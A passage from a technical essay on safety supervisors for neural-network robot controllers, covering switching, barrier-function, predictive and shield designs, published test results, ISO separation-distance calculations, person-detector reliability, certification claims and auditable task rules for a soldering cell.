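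If the network commands braking at 3 m/s², the supervisor passes the command unchanged. If the network commands a constant speed, the supervisor replaces this with braking at 2.5 m/s², the nearest acceptable command. For an arm with several joints and several limits, a program searches for the smallest correction that satisfies all the conditions.

γ determines how early the supervisor acts. With γ = 20 per second, the same axis could still accelerate at full power at 0.2 metres. A lower value gives gentler braking but slows the robot more often. Finding h is usually the hard part. It must account for the robot's limited braking force, or the supervisor may eventually require a correction that the motors can't deliver. This is easy for one axis but harder for a six-joint arm, whose braking distance depends on its position and load.

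A predictive safety filter avoids the need for such a formula by planning ahead. It calculates where the robot would be after the network's proposed command, then searches for a sequence of backup commands that would bring the robot from there to a safe state. If it finds one, it lets the proposed command through. If it doesn't, it looks for a similar command after which the robot could still reach a safe state.

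At 0.115 metres from the limit, for example, a predictive filter could let the axis continue at 1 m/s for another 10 milliseconds, because this and the braking afterwards take only 0.11 metres. It would reject full acceleration, which would take 0.1205 metres. The switch would already have taken over at 0.12 metres, because it has to allow for the worst possible command, whereas the filter checks the actual one. The filter therefore allows more freedom, but its search takes computing time in every cycle. If the search doesn't finish in time, the robot can follow the rest of the last successful plan, which still leads to a safe state.

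A shield works on a simplified model with a finite number of situations. For two arms that take turns at a shared tray, the model might record whether each arm is outside, approaching or above the tray, and the safety rule is that they must never both be above it. Before operation, a program works backwards from every forbidden situation, removes each action that could lead there, and stores the remaining actions in a table. During operation, the shield looks up the current situation and blocks any action not listed for it. This suits decisions such as which arm goes first, but is less suited to continuous motion, which needs a much larger table. If each joint of a six-axis arm had 100 possible positions and 20 speeds, the table would need 6.4 × 10^19 entries.

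For arms near people, the supervisor can compare reachable sets, the places that the arm and the person could occupy within a certain time. Suppose the next piece of motion takes 50 milliseconds and stopping afterwards takes 200. A hand moving at 2 m/s could travel half a metre in those 250 milliseconds. The supervisor surrounds the hand with a half-metre zone and approves the motion only if the arm, including its tool and load, stays outside the zone until it has stopped. Otherwise, the arm carries out the stop that the supervisor approved one step earlier. This check can show that the arm will have stopped before any contact, but it can't keep a person from walking into a stationary arm.

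### Cost, assumptions and auditability

| Design | Work at each check | What the engineer must provide | What an inspector can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Compare the state with a boundary | A backup controller and the region from which it can rescue the robot | A short rule and a record of each switch |
| Control barrier function | Solve a small optimisation problem | The formula h and a model of the motion | The formula and every correction |
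| Predictive safety filter | Search for a complete plan to a safe state | A model of the motion, a safe final state and a fast search program | The stored plans, though the search program may be long |
| Shield | Look up an action in a table | A finite model of the robot and its surroundings | The rule and the model |
| Reachable-set check | Test whether two volumes overlap | Limits on how fast the arm and the person can move | The speed limits and the stored volumes |

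All five depend on a model of how the robot moves. If a worn brake delivers 4 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, each will intervene too late. The simplest rules can also be very cautious. The switch must allow for the worst possible command, so it restricts the robot's working space even when the network's commands are safe.

The switch is the easiest design to audit if someone has worked out its boundary in advance. An inspector can recalculate the 0.1205-metre boundary by hand and compare the records with it. A predictive filter is harder to audit because the inspector has to trust a search program or check each of its plans separately, but the filter's smooth corrections cause fewer abrupt stops.

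An integrator can get the advantages of both by running a barrier function or predictive filter on an ordinary computer and a simple protective stop on the safety controller. If the filter makes a mistake, the protective stop halts the robot, so mistakes in the more complicated program affect availability rather than safety. This matches the arrangement Winther and Fredriksen prefer. It works only if the protective stop covers the relevant hazard. For example, a scanner that detects people won't react when the network is about to drop a part.

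### What happened in tests

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER by flying a simulated drone for 104 hours between random points in a model city, a total of about 1,500 kilometres. The backup controllers prevented a potential failure 109 times, and the high-performance controllers flew the drone more than 96 per cent of the time. On one short route, the drone took 10 seconds with the high-performance controller alone, 24 with the backup controller alone and 14 with switching between the two.

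The drone also crashed 34 times. Each time, the decision module switched as intended, but the computer did not run the backup controller in time. This delay violated one of the theorem's conditions, so the crashes do not contradict the theorem. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left this for later work.

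The paper's wording suggests that the 34 crashes are in addition to the 109 prevented failures. If so, almost one dangerous situation in four ended in a crash. With a supervisor this unreliable, safety still depends heavily on the quality of the high-performance controller, because halving the number of dangerous situations would have roughly halved the number of crashes.

Nesti and colleagues guarded against such interference with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network, while the other runs the supervisor and the backup controller and has sole access to the motors. The supervisor also switches to the backup controller if the network's output arrives late.

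Their first test used a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor keeps balanced upright. The team estimated the range of angles and speeds from which a simple backup controller could restore the balance. When someone pushed the rod, the supervisor switched to the backup controller, which brought the rod back upright. The slowest of 10,000 measured exchanges with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond control period. A slower exchange would have triggered the backup controller, so the narrow margin is mainly a risk to availability.

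A more serious weakness is that the supervisor checks the pendulum's present state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this prediction. They left it out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable range was cautious, and the problem never arose in their experiments. For the axis, the equivalent would be switching at 0.1 metres instead of 0.12 and relying on the brakes to perform better than specified.

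The second test used a small four-wheeled rover in a corridor. A laser scanner measured distances ten times a second, and the supervisor capped the speed at 1.5 m/s in an outer zone and 1 m/s in a nearer one. In the nearest zone, the supervisor stopped the rover until a person confirmed it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the supervisor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate a cyberattack. The speed caps took effect at several points, and the rover reached the end without a safety stop.

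Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's top speed of 1 m/s, but the simulated attack removed that limit. The successful run is encouraging, but a safety argument that must hold whatever the network does can't depend on the network limiting its own speed.

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used the same model of rover for inspecting a nuclear waste store. Their supervisor's only rule is to stop the rover when an obstacle comes within 5 centimetres. They used a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, to show that whenever the supervisor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the rover has stopped. They also modelled the small program that passes speed commands to the motors and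 proved that it replaces every command with zero after a stop request.

In laboratory tests, the researchers moved obstacles into the rover's path, and the rover stopped each time it detected one within the limit. In simulation, the supervisor intervened so often that the researchers had to adjust the route planner.

An inspector could read the stop rule in a minute, but the proof does not show that the rover will stop in time to avoid a collision. The proven property requires only that the rover stop "eventually", so even a very late stop would satisfy it. The 5-centimetre limit also ignores speed. With the brakes of the example axis, this distance would be enough only below about 0.7 m/s, even with no delay. The supervisor shares its laser scanner and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could disable both. Benjumea and colleagues accept this for a prototype and intend to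 separate the two systems later.

Of these tests, the one closest to a factory cell took place entirely in simulation. In *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS describes a project it carried out for Hitachi. A simulated arm moved a workpiece to a target while a worker entered the workspace in different ways. The researchers trained the arm's motion planner by reinforcement learning, listed the ways it could fail, and surrounded it with several protective measures that they call a safety envelope.

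The evaluation measured how many of 10,000 scenarios the arm completed safely and how many it completed successfully. Each protective measure improved safety, and combining them all improved it further. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely by itself, which reduced availability. Fraunhofer IKS considers the loss of productivity acceptable.

The institute gives no percentages, so a factory manager can't tell whether "acceptable" means one lost cycle in a thousand or one in ten. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had been safe, the test would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 are unsafe. That result would apply to the simulated worker's movements, which may differ from those of real workers.

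Besides unnecessary interventions, availability can also suffer when a robot switches back and forth between its learned and backup controllers without finishing its task. Each time, the learned controller may lose some progress before the backup controller takes over. Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila (2026), in *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL*, treat this loss as a debt. The learned controller regains control only after the backup controller has made more progress than the learned controller can lose in the step that triggers a switch. Each full cycle then brings the robot closer to its goal by at least a fixed amount, so it can't switch forever.

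In 20 simulated runs, a robot reached its goal every time with this rule and 18 times without it. The two failed runs ended because the supervisor found no permitted way to continue. The learned and backup controllers each reached the goal in all 20 runs when working alone, so the simulation does not show that the robot needed a supervisor. The team then tried the rule on a real mobile robot weighing 6,000 kilograms, with a check every 50 milliseconds. In 24 trials, the backup controller took over eight times and later returned control each time. The researchers proved their guarantee only under conditions they did not verify for the real machine.

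None of these hardware tests involved an industrial arm. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) likewise puts a neural controller under two safety layers on a wheeled machine. Tests on vehicles and pendulums can show that switching works and how fast it is, but not whether a supervisor would work on an arm that carries sharp parts, reaches into other machines and shares a workbench with people.

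### When stopping is dangerous

Standing still is usually safe for a rover in an empty corridor, but Benjumea and colleagues point out that a robot may stop close to a hazard. Their supervisor blocks every movement after a stop request, even movement away from the obstacle, so a rover that stops beside a wall may have to wait for help. Stopping is more often unsafe for robot arms because they hold, heat or press on things. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can itself create risks.

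A held load limits how hard the robot can brake. If the gripper on the example axis holds a heavy part that will slip when the axis brakes harder than 2 m/s², the axis needs 0.25 metres to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.1. Allowing for 10 milliseconds of acceleration, the supervisor must switch at about 0.29 metres from the limit. If it still uses the boundary for an empty gripper, it will switch too late, and the robot will either drop the part or pass the limit.

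The gripper has to keep holding its part after the arm stops. A suction gripper may release its part when the pump loses power, so cutting power to the whole cell may drop the load on someone. Integrators can use a gripper that stays closed without power, or keep the pump on a separate supply. If nobody is underneath, they may also have the arm lower its load before switching off.

If an arm stops with a heated nozzle against a plastic part, the danger grows because the nozzle can melt the part or start a fire, even after the heater has switched off. The safe state is therefore away from the part with the heater off, but the arm has to move to reach it, and a person may have just come near. The integrator has to decide in advance which danger takes priority and leave a path along which the arm can retreat without touching anyone. If no such path exists, the supervisor should not let the network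 bring the hot tool to that position.

Stopping an arm that has already trapped someone keeps the pressure on. Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (2026) recounts the death of Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan whom a robot arm crushed in 1981. His colleagues could not help him until someone managed to shut the robot down. They did not know how to switch it off, although opening the safety fence would have cut its power. Even without power, an arm's brakes can keep a person pinned.

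A backup controller could reverse the last movement by a few centimetres, but this may cause a new injury if a hand is caught on the other side of the arm or a sharp tool has entered the body. Releasing the brakes by hand can let the arm sink onto the person. The integrator has to plan the rescue for each cell, and workers have to practise it. Software alone can't make the third premise true, which is a strong reason to design the cell to prevent trapping, with wide gaps and low forces.

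Cutting power to a balancing humanoid isn't safe, because its legs go limp and it falls. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds during the fall. The drone in Desai and colleagues' work can't safely switch off its motors in the air either. Their supervisor orders a landing while the battery still has enough charge to descend from the greatest height the drone has reached, even if the other controller uses as much power as it can before the next switch. A humanoid would likewise need enough power, time and floor space to kneel or sit down.

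A humanoid's backup controller must also keep it balanced, which is much harder than braking. If only a neural network can do this well enough, the supervisor has no proven controller to switch to, and the four-premise argument fails. The integrator can then restrict the humanoid to movements from which a simpler controller can recover, or keep people out of the area where it could fall.

Each of these cases requires a different response, so the supervisor has to track what the robot is doing as well as where it is. This makes its program longer and harder to check. Gill-Lakhowal recommends defining approved exits in advance and testing them by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random moments. For a cell with a heavy part and a hot tool, the test would have to include times when the gripper is closing, when the arm is lifting and when the tool is touching the part.

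## Detecting people near the robot

A supervisor with the rule "stop if a person is within one metre" depends on the equipment that detects the person. An inspector can read and test the rule in minutes, but must also check whether one metre is far enough and whether the sensor will report everyone who comes that close. If the sensor is a camera with a neural network, the rule depends on a black box. It is then hard to defend the second premise of the safety argument, that the supervisor recognises each hazardous state in time.

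### The separation distance

For speed and separation monitoring, the integrator calculates how far away a person must be when the robot begins to stop. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the formula in ISO/TS 15066:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time T_r runs from when the person reaches the limit until the brakes begin to act, and T_s is the braking time that follows. S_s is the robot's braking distance. The intrusion allowance C is how far a hand or foot can get past the sensor before it is detected. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

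Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes evenly for 0.3 seconds:

| Term | Calculation | Distance in metres |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot travel before braking | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Braking distance | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Intrusion allowance | Chosen for the sensor | 0.20 |
| Position uncertainties | Person and robot together | 0.10 |
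| Separation distance | | 1.19 |

A one-metre rule is too short for this robot. The person and the robot together cover 0.89 metres before the robot stops, which leaves 0.11 metres for allowances that should total 0.30 metres.

During the reaction time, the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, so each extra 0.1 seconds adds 0.26 metres to the required separation distance. A larger neural network that finds people more reliably but takes 0.2 seconds longer per image would increase that distance to 1.71 metres.

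The calculation also assumes that the robot holds its speed until the brakes act, but a learned controller may not do so. If the robot accelerates at 5 m/s² during the 0.1 seconds, it reaches 1.5 m/s, takes longer to brake, and needs 1.64 metres. The integrator can either calculate with the highest speed the robot could reach or have the safety controller enforce a speed limit.

The supervisor can solve the formula for the robot's speed and slow the arm as the person comes closer, instead of stopping it at a fixed distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and a total allowance of 0.25 metres. With these settings, the arm may approach a walking person at 1.02 m/s from 1.5 metres away and at 0.56 m/s from one metre. At half a metre, it must nearly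 stop.

### What the standards specify

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers speed and separation monitoring in clause 5.14.5 and the separation distance in the normative Annex L. Values for human speed come from ISO 13855, which covers where to place safeguards. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a summary by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives the 2024 edition's basic formula for the distance as S = K × T + D_DS + Z. K, the human speed, is 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for an arm or hand, and T is the overall response time, including braking. If engineers measure T, they use the longest of ten measurements. When the calculation with 2 m/s gives more than half a metre, they may repeat it with 1.6 m/s, but the distance must not drop below half a metre.

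Controls, Drives & Automation explains that the allowance C is now called D_DS. When the hazard moves and the direction of the person's approach is unknown, the 2024 edition adds a term for the distance the machine travels. For the example robot, this term is 0.25 metres, equal to its combined reaction and braking distances.

Integrators need to check which edition of ISO 13855 they are working to. ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition, and when a reference is dated, only the cited edition applies. The newer edition's supplements therefore do not automatically apply to someone who follows ISO 10218-2. The walking speed is 1.6 m/s in both editions.

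The assumed human speed can affect the separation distance more than the choice of edition does. For experiments with a small arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* assumes a maximum human speed of 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. If the arm brakes evenly, the separation distance is about 0.35 metres. It would be 0.53 metres at the standard walking speed and 0.63 metres at the standard hand speed. A maximum of 0.8 m/s may be realistic for someone seated at a bench, but the integrator would have to justify it to an inspector.

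The intrusion allowance depends on the sensor. For a light curtain across the open side of a robot cell, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses C = 8(d − 14), where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a 14-millimetre finger needs no allowance, while one that detects only objects of 40 millimetres or more needs 208 millimetres, close to the allowance in the example.

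Integrators depend on the robot's maker for data on the braking term. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), if a robot has no safety function that limits stopping time or distance, its maker must report measurements at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, payload and extension. A learned planner may combine speed, payload and extension freely, for example by swinging the heaviest part at full reach, so the integrator should use the worst combination unless something prevents the robot from reaching it.

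Even correct values can become outdated. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which the reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, the deceleration drops to 1.2 m/s², and the sensor uncertainty increases by 0.1 metres. The required distance rises from about 1.9 to 2.86 metres, and the weaker braking accounts for 0.7 metres of the increase. A robot two metres from a person, which met the original requirement, is then 0.86 metres too close. Heat, heavier loads, wear and dirty sensors can cause such changes. The paper recommends checking measurements against ranges that engineers have already validated, rather than putting each new measurement into the formula as if it were exact.

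### Conventional sensors and learned detectors

Conventional safety sensors detect objects without having to recognise people, so nobody has to specify what a person looks like. A light curtain stops the robot when anything blocks a beam. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test cell at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where laser scanners measured the position and speed of people "or any moving objects". Such sensors also stop the robot for a trolley or a cardboard box, which is a nuisance.

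A light curtain lets the robot run only while light reaches the receiver, confirming that the opening is clear. Many faults are therefore harmless, because the robot halts if dirt covers the receiver or a light source fails. With a neural network that detects people, the robot usually runs unless the network detects someone. The network's output is the same whether the cell is empty or it has failed to detect a worker.

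The ratings below are typical for safety-rated products and vary between models.

| Sensor | Coverage | Typical certified level | How it can miss someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | A flat opening | Up to PL e | The person is already inside or reaches around the beams |
| Laser scanner | A flat area, often near the floor | PL d | An arm reaches over the area, or an obstacle hides the person |
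| Safety-rated 3D camera or radar | A volume | PL c or PL d | Another object hides the person, or the signal coming back is too weak |
| Proximity sensor on the arm | A short distance around the arm | Up to PL d | The arm moves too fast for the range, or its tool sticks out beyond the sensors |
| Camera with learned human detection | A volume, often including posture | No usual level | The person's clothing, posture or lighting is unfamiliar |

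The NIST engineer Joe Falco told Tech Briefs that standards leave the choice largely to the integrator. One of his installations used laser scanners at ankle height. These detect a person's legs, but a worker can lean forward and reach over the scanned area, so the integrator has to add roughly an arm's length to the separation distance, which is more than the 0.2 metres in the example.

Learned detectors can reduce unnecessary stops because they distinguish a worker from a trolley, or someone who wants to load the machine from someone walking past. They can also use ordinary cameras, which cover a large area cheaply. These are good reasons to use them, but they concern the robot's availability. A simple sensor that cannot tell a person from a box has an advantage for the protective stop, because it can trigger the stop without making that distinction.

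A learned detector can help without becoming part of the safety function if it can only slow the robot further than the conventional sensors require. If it misses someone, the robot is no less safe than it would be without the detector, as long as workers haven't come to rely on the extra slowing. If the detector can permit a higher speed when it finds nobody, people's safety depends on its detections, and the integrator has to show that they are reliable.

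### Misses that come together

A low error rate for single images is weak evidence of this reliability, because misses tend to cluster, as with the kneeling worker in grey overalls. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1 per cent of images and the supervisor has three images in which to react. The chance of missing the person in all three is 0.01³, or one in a million, if the errors are independent, but it stays near 1 per cent if sunlight through an open loading door blinds the camera for all three.

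Real detectors probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If one miss in ten comes from a cause that lasts for all three images and the others are independent, the chance of three misses is about 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009³, or one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the lasting cause. For that part to fall to one in a million, only one miss in 10,000 could have a lasting cause. Taking more images during the same second does not help if the sunlight lasts for the whole second.

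Engineers can check for this problem in factory recordings by counting how often one miss follows another. At an overall miss rate of 1 per cent, independent errors would mean that only 1 per cent of misses are followed by a second. If the figure is instead 90 per cent, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent. Suppliers that publish only the overall miss rate omit how often misses repeat, which is the figure integrators need most.

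The integrator can allow for short misses by increasing the separation distance, but no practical distance is enough if the detector keeps missing someone who is approaching. At 30 images a second, three missed images delay the stop by 0.1 seconds, which requires another 0.26 metres. During a two-second miss, a person walks 3.2 metres, so she could cross the entire 1.19-metre separation distance and reach the robot before it begins to brake.

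Even the optimistic figure would not be good enough by itself for a main safety function. If people approach the robot ten times an hour and the detector misses one approach in a million, it fails about ten times in a million hours. That rate is at the boundary between PL a and PL b, while the usual requirement is PL d.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to combine sensors that fail for different reasons. Parma and colleagues track people's joints with a camera and check their position with a second sensor that includes radar. Glare that keeps a camera from seeing a person has little effect on radar. But a steel cabinet can hide a person from both, so their failures are not fully independent.

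In *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype cell with a small robot and a lathe. The cell combines cameras with radio tags in workers' coveralls. A neural network finds operators in the images, and a module with written if-then rules decides whether to raise an alarm or send a stop signal. The module has two output channels, and the machines stop if the channels disagree or the signal fails. Ordinary safety equipment remains in place. The researchers acknowledge that the combined system's performance level is difficult to determine.

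They also argue that using two kinds of sensor reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, because both sensors would have to fail together, but the effect depends on the rule that combines them. Suppose each sensor misses 1 per cent of people and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of checks, all independently. If either sensor can stop the robot, the chance of a miss falls to 0.01 per cent but false alarms rise to 1.99 per cent. If both must detect a person before the robot stops, the figures are reversed. The integrator would normally let either sensor trigger a protective stop and accept the additional interruptions. Detecting a visitor without a tag would still depend entirely on the camera.

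Another remedy is to treat any space the sensors cannot see as occupied. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012), an early paper from NIST, adds a check for hidden areas to a tracking system with several laser scanners. If a crate blocks the view, the supervisor must assume someone could walk out from behind it at any moment.

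If a hidden area begins 0.8 metres from the example robot, the robot may approach it at only 0.52 m/s instead of 1 m/s, even if nobody goes there all day. A misplaced pallet could halve the robot's speed for a whole shift. More sensors or a tidier floor would recover some of the lost time.

Plausibility checks compare the detector's output with things that must be true. A person cannot vanish from the middle of a room, so if the detector loses someone there, the supervisor should assume the person is still present. It should then expand the area where the person might be, moving its edge outward by 1.6 metres every second. If a depth camera measures a solid object where the floor should be empty, the supervisor can treat it as a person whether or not the network recognises it. A marker on the wall can show that the camera has moved or its lens is dirty.

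The checks have gaps too. A check for people who disappear from the detector's records will miss a worker the detector never found, and detecting a marker in good light does not show that the network can recognise someone in shadow. Waiting for three detections in a row before stopping the robot avoids some false alarms, but at 30 images a second, the delay from the two additional images requires another 0.17 metres of distance.

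Power and force limiting can protect someone whom every sensor has missed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes the calculation. The integrator uses a body part's stiffness and the force it can tolerate to set a maximum contact energy, then converts that energy into a speed limit. Suppose the body part tolerates 200 newtons and has a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre. Modelled as a spring, it can absorb F²/(2k) = 0.4 joules. If the moving part of the robot and the body part have effective masses of 10 kilograms each, their reduced mass is 5 kilograms. Setting ½ × 5 × v² equal to 0.4 joules gives a speed limit of 0.4 m/s.

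If the robot's speed is limited to 0.4 m/s, a person the detector misses would receive a push that she can tolerate, provided that the robot does not clamp her and holds nothing sharp. The integrator must keep the limit in force even when the detector reports an empty cell, because lifting it would leave a missed person unprotected. The robot therefore has to move slowly all day, and its movements take two and a half times as long as they would at 1 m/s.

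### The effect on production

Parma and colleagues show in simulation how much separation monitoring can slow a robot when a person stays close to it. In runs of 15,000 seconds, an arm with standard monitoring averaged 15 per cent of its normal speed and completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task. With another controller, which let it swerve around the person, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed far from its planned path and could have hit nearby equipment. The difference in laps is a poor forecast for a factory because the simulated person followed a recording and never stepped aside to let the robot finish, as a real worker might.

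*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but more relevant effect from a trial in two working factories. The researchers mounted a camera above robot cells where a laser scanner provided the protective stop. A neural network tracked people's movements over several shifts and distinguished those working at the cell from those passing by.

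The researchers used the recordings to choose a better size for the protective field, the area in which the scanner stops the robot if it detects someone. A large field lets the robot move fast because it has more room to brake, but passers-by often enter the field and stop the robot. A smaller field causes fewer stops but requires a lower speed or harder braking. For each possible field, a program replayed the recorded movements, counted the stops and weighed the time lost to them against the time lost to slower motion.

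In one cell, the program proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. Productivity rose by 9 per cent on average across the two cells. Confidentiality agreements kept the researchers from publishing the full data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from the new settings.

The arrangement shows how a black box can improve a safety system without weakening it. The camera never controls the robot, and a safety engineer reviews each proposal and runs the normal acceptance tests on it. If the network miscounts passers-by, the factory gets a less productive field, but the field still has to satisfy the separation formula. The two companies allowed the installation only because the camera is kept separate from the robot's controls in this way.

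No other company agreed to take part. Some had concerns about data protection. The participants were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. In an earlier survey of German integrators that Bajrami and colleagues cite, 75 per cent said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. Many cells may therefore keep slow or oversized settings even when better ones would be equally safe.

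### What companies have certified

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (February 2026) announced what the company calls the first certified high-speed industrial arm that needs no fence. The arm carries 5 kilograms, reaches 0.9 metres and moves at up to 10 m/s. Built-in sensors measure the distance to nearby objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly. According to the company, SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, certified the arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and all of its safety features meet PL d.

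This certificate is significant if the company describes it correctly, because it covers the detection of approaching objects as well as the brakes. It does not show that anyone has certified a neural network to recognise people. The company advertises "Physical AI", but it describes the detection as range-based and does not say whether any of it is learned. A range sensor can stop the arm for any object, as a scanner does.

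The certificate also covers the robot under Part 1 of ISO 10218, while the integrator remains responsible for the tool, the parts and the layout under Part 2. Higher speed makes the integrator's work harder because the arm needs more distance from people. If the arm approached a walking person at 10 m/s, with the same reaction time, braking time and allowances as the example robot, it would need 3.44 metres of separation. A buyer would need the arm's stopping times and sensor range to judge how often it can use its top speed near people, but Mantis Robotics' announcement gives neither.

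NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a platform on which other companies can build safety functions, including learned ones. Its computer, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island", a processor with its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA describes this processor as SIL 3 capable, meaning that designers can use it in a SIL 3 safety function if the rest of the function also qualifies. The software can keep AI programs and safety programs in separate virtual machines, much like the design that Nesti and colleagues tested. NVIDIA states that the German testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed that its work for cars and robots complies with safety standards.

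Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the NVIDIA platform into its system for detecting people. NVIDIA presents this as a way to speed up development. The SIL 3 rating applies to the safety island and, like other hardware ratings, does not cover cases where the detector misses a person.

Certified human tracking seems to be reaching the market. Parma and colleagues attribute this to IEC TS 61496-4-3, a 2022 specification for stereo vision, which can calculate distances from two camera images by geometry alone. A certificate under this specification therefore does not by itself show that a learned detector has passed. A buyer should ask the supplier whether the certificate covers the network's own missed detections, and for which clothing, postures, lighting and distances.

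For a humanoid, even a certified detector would leave the separation distance uncertain. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a design with parts capable of PL e or SIL 3 but does not claim that level for the complete robot. The stopping time depends on the balancing software, which nobody has certified, and on where the robot is in its stride when the stop signal arrives. The robot may also be walking towards the person, so the design limits its speed and route and uses the longest measured stopping time to calculate the distance.

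## Auditable rules and explanations

A robot can stay within its limits on distance, speed and force and still endanger a worker by handing over a bottle of acid instead of water. A supervisor that checks only those limits would not intervene. To cover such hazards, engineers write rules about the task itself, such as which objects the robot may handle and in what order. An assessor, the outside expert who judges whether the robot is safe, has to check those rules. Developers may also give the assessor explanations of what the robot's neural networks do, but it is unclear how useful these are.

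### What people can know about a decision

Suppose a robot refuses to pick up a metal bracket because a rule forbids parts hotter than 60 °C. The decision is transparent if people can read the rule. It is interpretable if someone who knows the situation can predict the refusal. It is explainable if the system gives a reason afterwards, such as "part too hot". It is auditable if an outsider can read the rule, use records to reconstruct why the robot refused this bracket, and check the result.

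A system can have some of these properties without the others:

| System | What people have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| 400 published rules with many exceptions | They can read every rule (transparent) | They can't predict how the rules combine (not interpretable) |
| A sealed device that always refuses parts above 60 °C | They can predict each refusal (interpretable) | They can't read its program (not transparent) |
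| A neural network that prints a reason with each refusal | They get a reason (explainable) | They can't tell whether the reason matches the calculation |
| One short rule and no records | They can read the rule and predict the refusal | They can't find out later whether the bracket was hot or the thermometer was faulty (not auditable) |

Records alone do not make a decision auditable. If a factory stores every camera image and the exact version of a network, an inspector can run the network again and get the same decision, but still won't know why the network made it. A correct explanation is also of little use to someone who can't follow it. SafeTRANS therefore treats producing explanations and making them understandable as separate research problems. In its roadmap, SafeTRANS also assumes that a system is safe before anyone explains it, so the explanation adds to the safety argument but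 doesn't replace it.

### Rules for tasks and plans

A state machine lists the situations a robot can be in and the permitted changes between them. A gripper might be empty, holding a board or holding a tool. If the list has no change from "holding a board" to "holding a tool", the supervisor refuses any command to take a tool until the robot has put the board down. An inspector can check a short list, but each new property it tracks multiplies the number of situations. Three gripper states, four temperature ranges and five arm positions make 60 situations.

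A behaviour tree arranges checks and actions as branches, and the software runs through them from the top many times a second. A "sequence" runs its branches in order and stops at the first one that fails. A "fallback" tries its branches in order until one succeeds. If an engineer puts the check "nobody is in the cell" before the action "move the hot tool" in a sequence, the movement ends as soon as the check fails. The same check placed after the action would do nothing until the tool had moved.

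A temporal-logic monitor checks rules about order and time while the robot works. In the usual notation, G means "at every moment" and F≤30 means "at some moment within the next 30 seconds". The rule G(iron taken → F≤30 iron in stand) requires the robot to return a soldering iron to its stand within 30 seconds of taking it. The monitor starts a clock each time the robot takes the iron and reports a violation if the clock runs out before the iron is back. Without the time limit, the monitor could never report a violation, because the robot might still return the iron later. The proof for Benjumea and colleagues' rover had the same weakness, because it showed only that the rover would "eventually" stop.

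Before the robot moves, a plan checker works out how each proposed step in turn would change the cell and compares the result with the rules. Unlike a shield, which blocks single actions, it can reject a plan because the fifth step is dangerous, even if the first four are harmless.

### A bad plan in a soldering cell

In this example, a robot solders circuit boards and cleans them with a flammable solvent. A learned planner proposes the steps, and the supervisor enforces five rules:

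| Rule | Formal version |
|---|---|
| 1. The robot picks up a container only if its scanned code matches the job order | G(pick up container → code matches) |
| 2. An iron hotter than 60 °C must be in the gripper or in its stand | G(iron above 60 °C → in gripper or in stand) |
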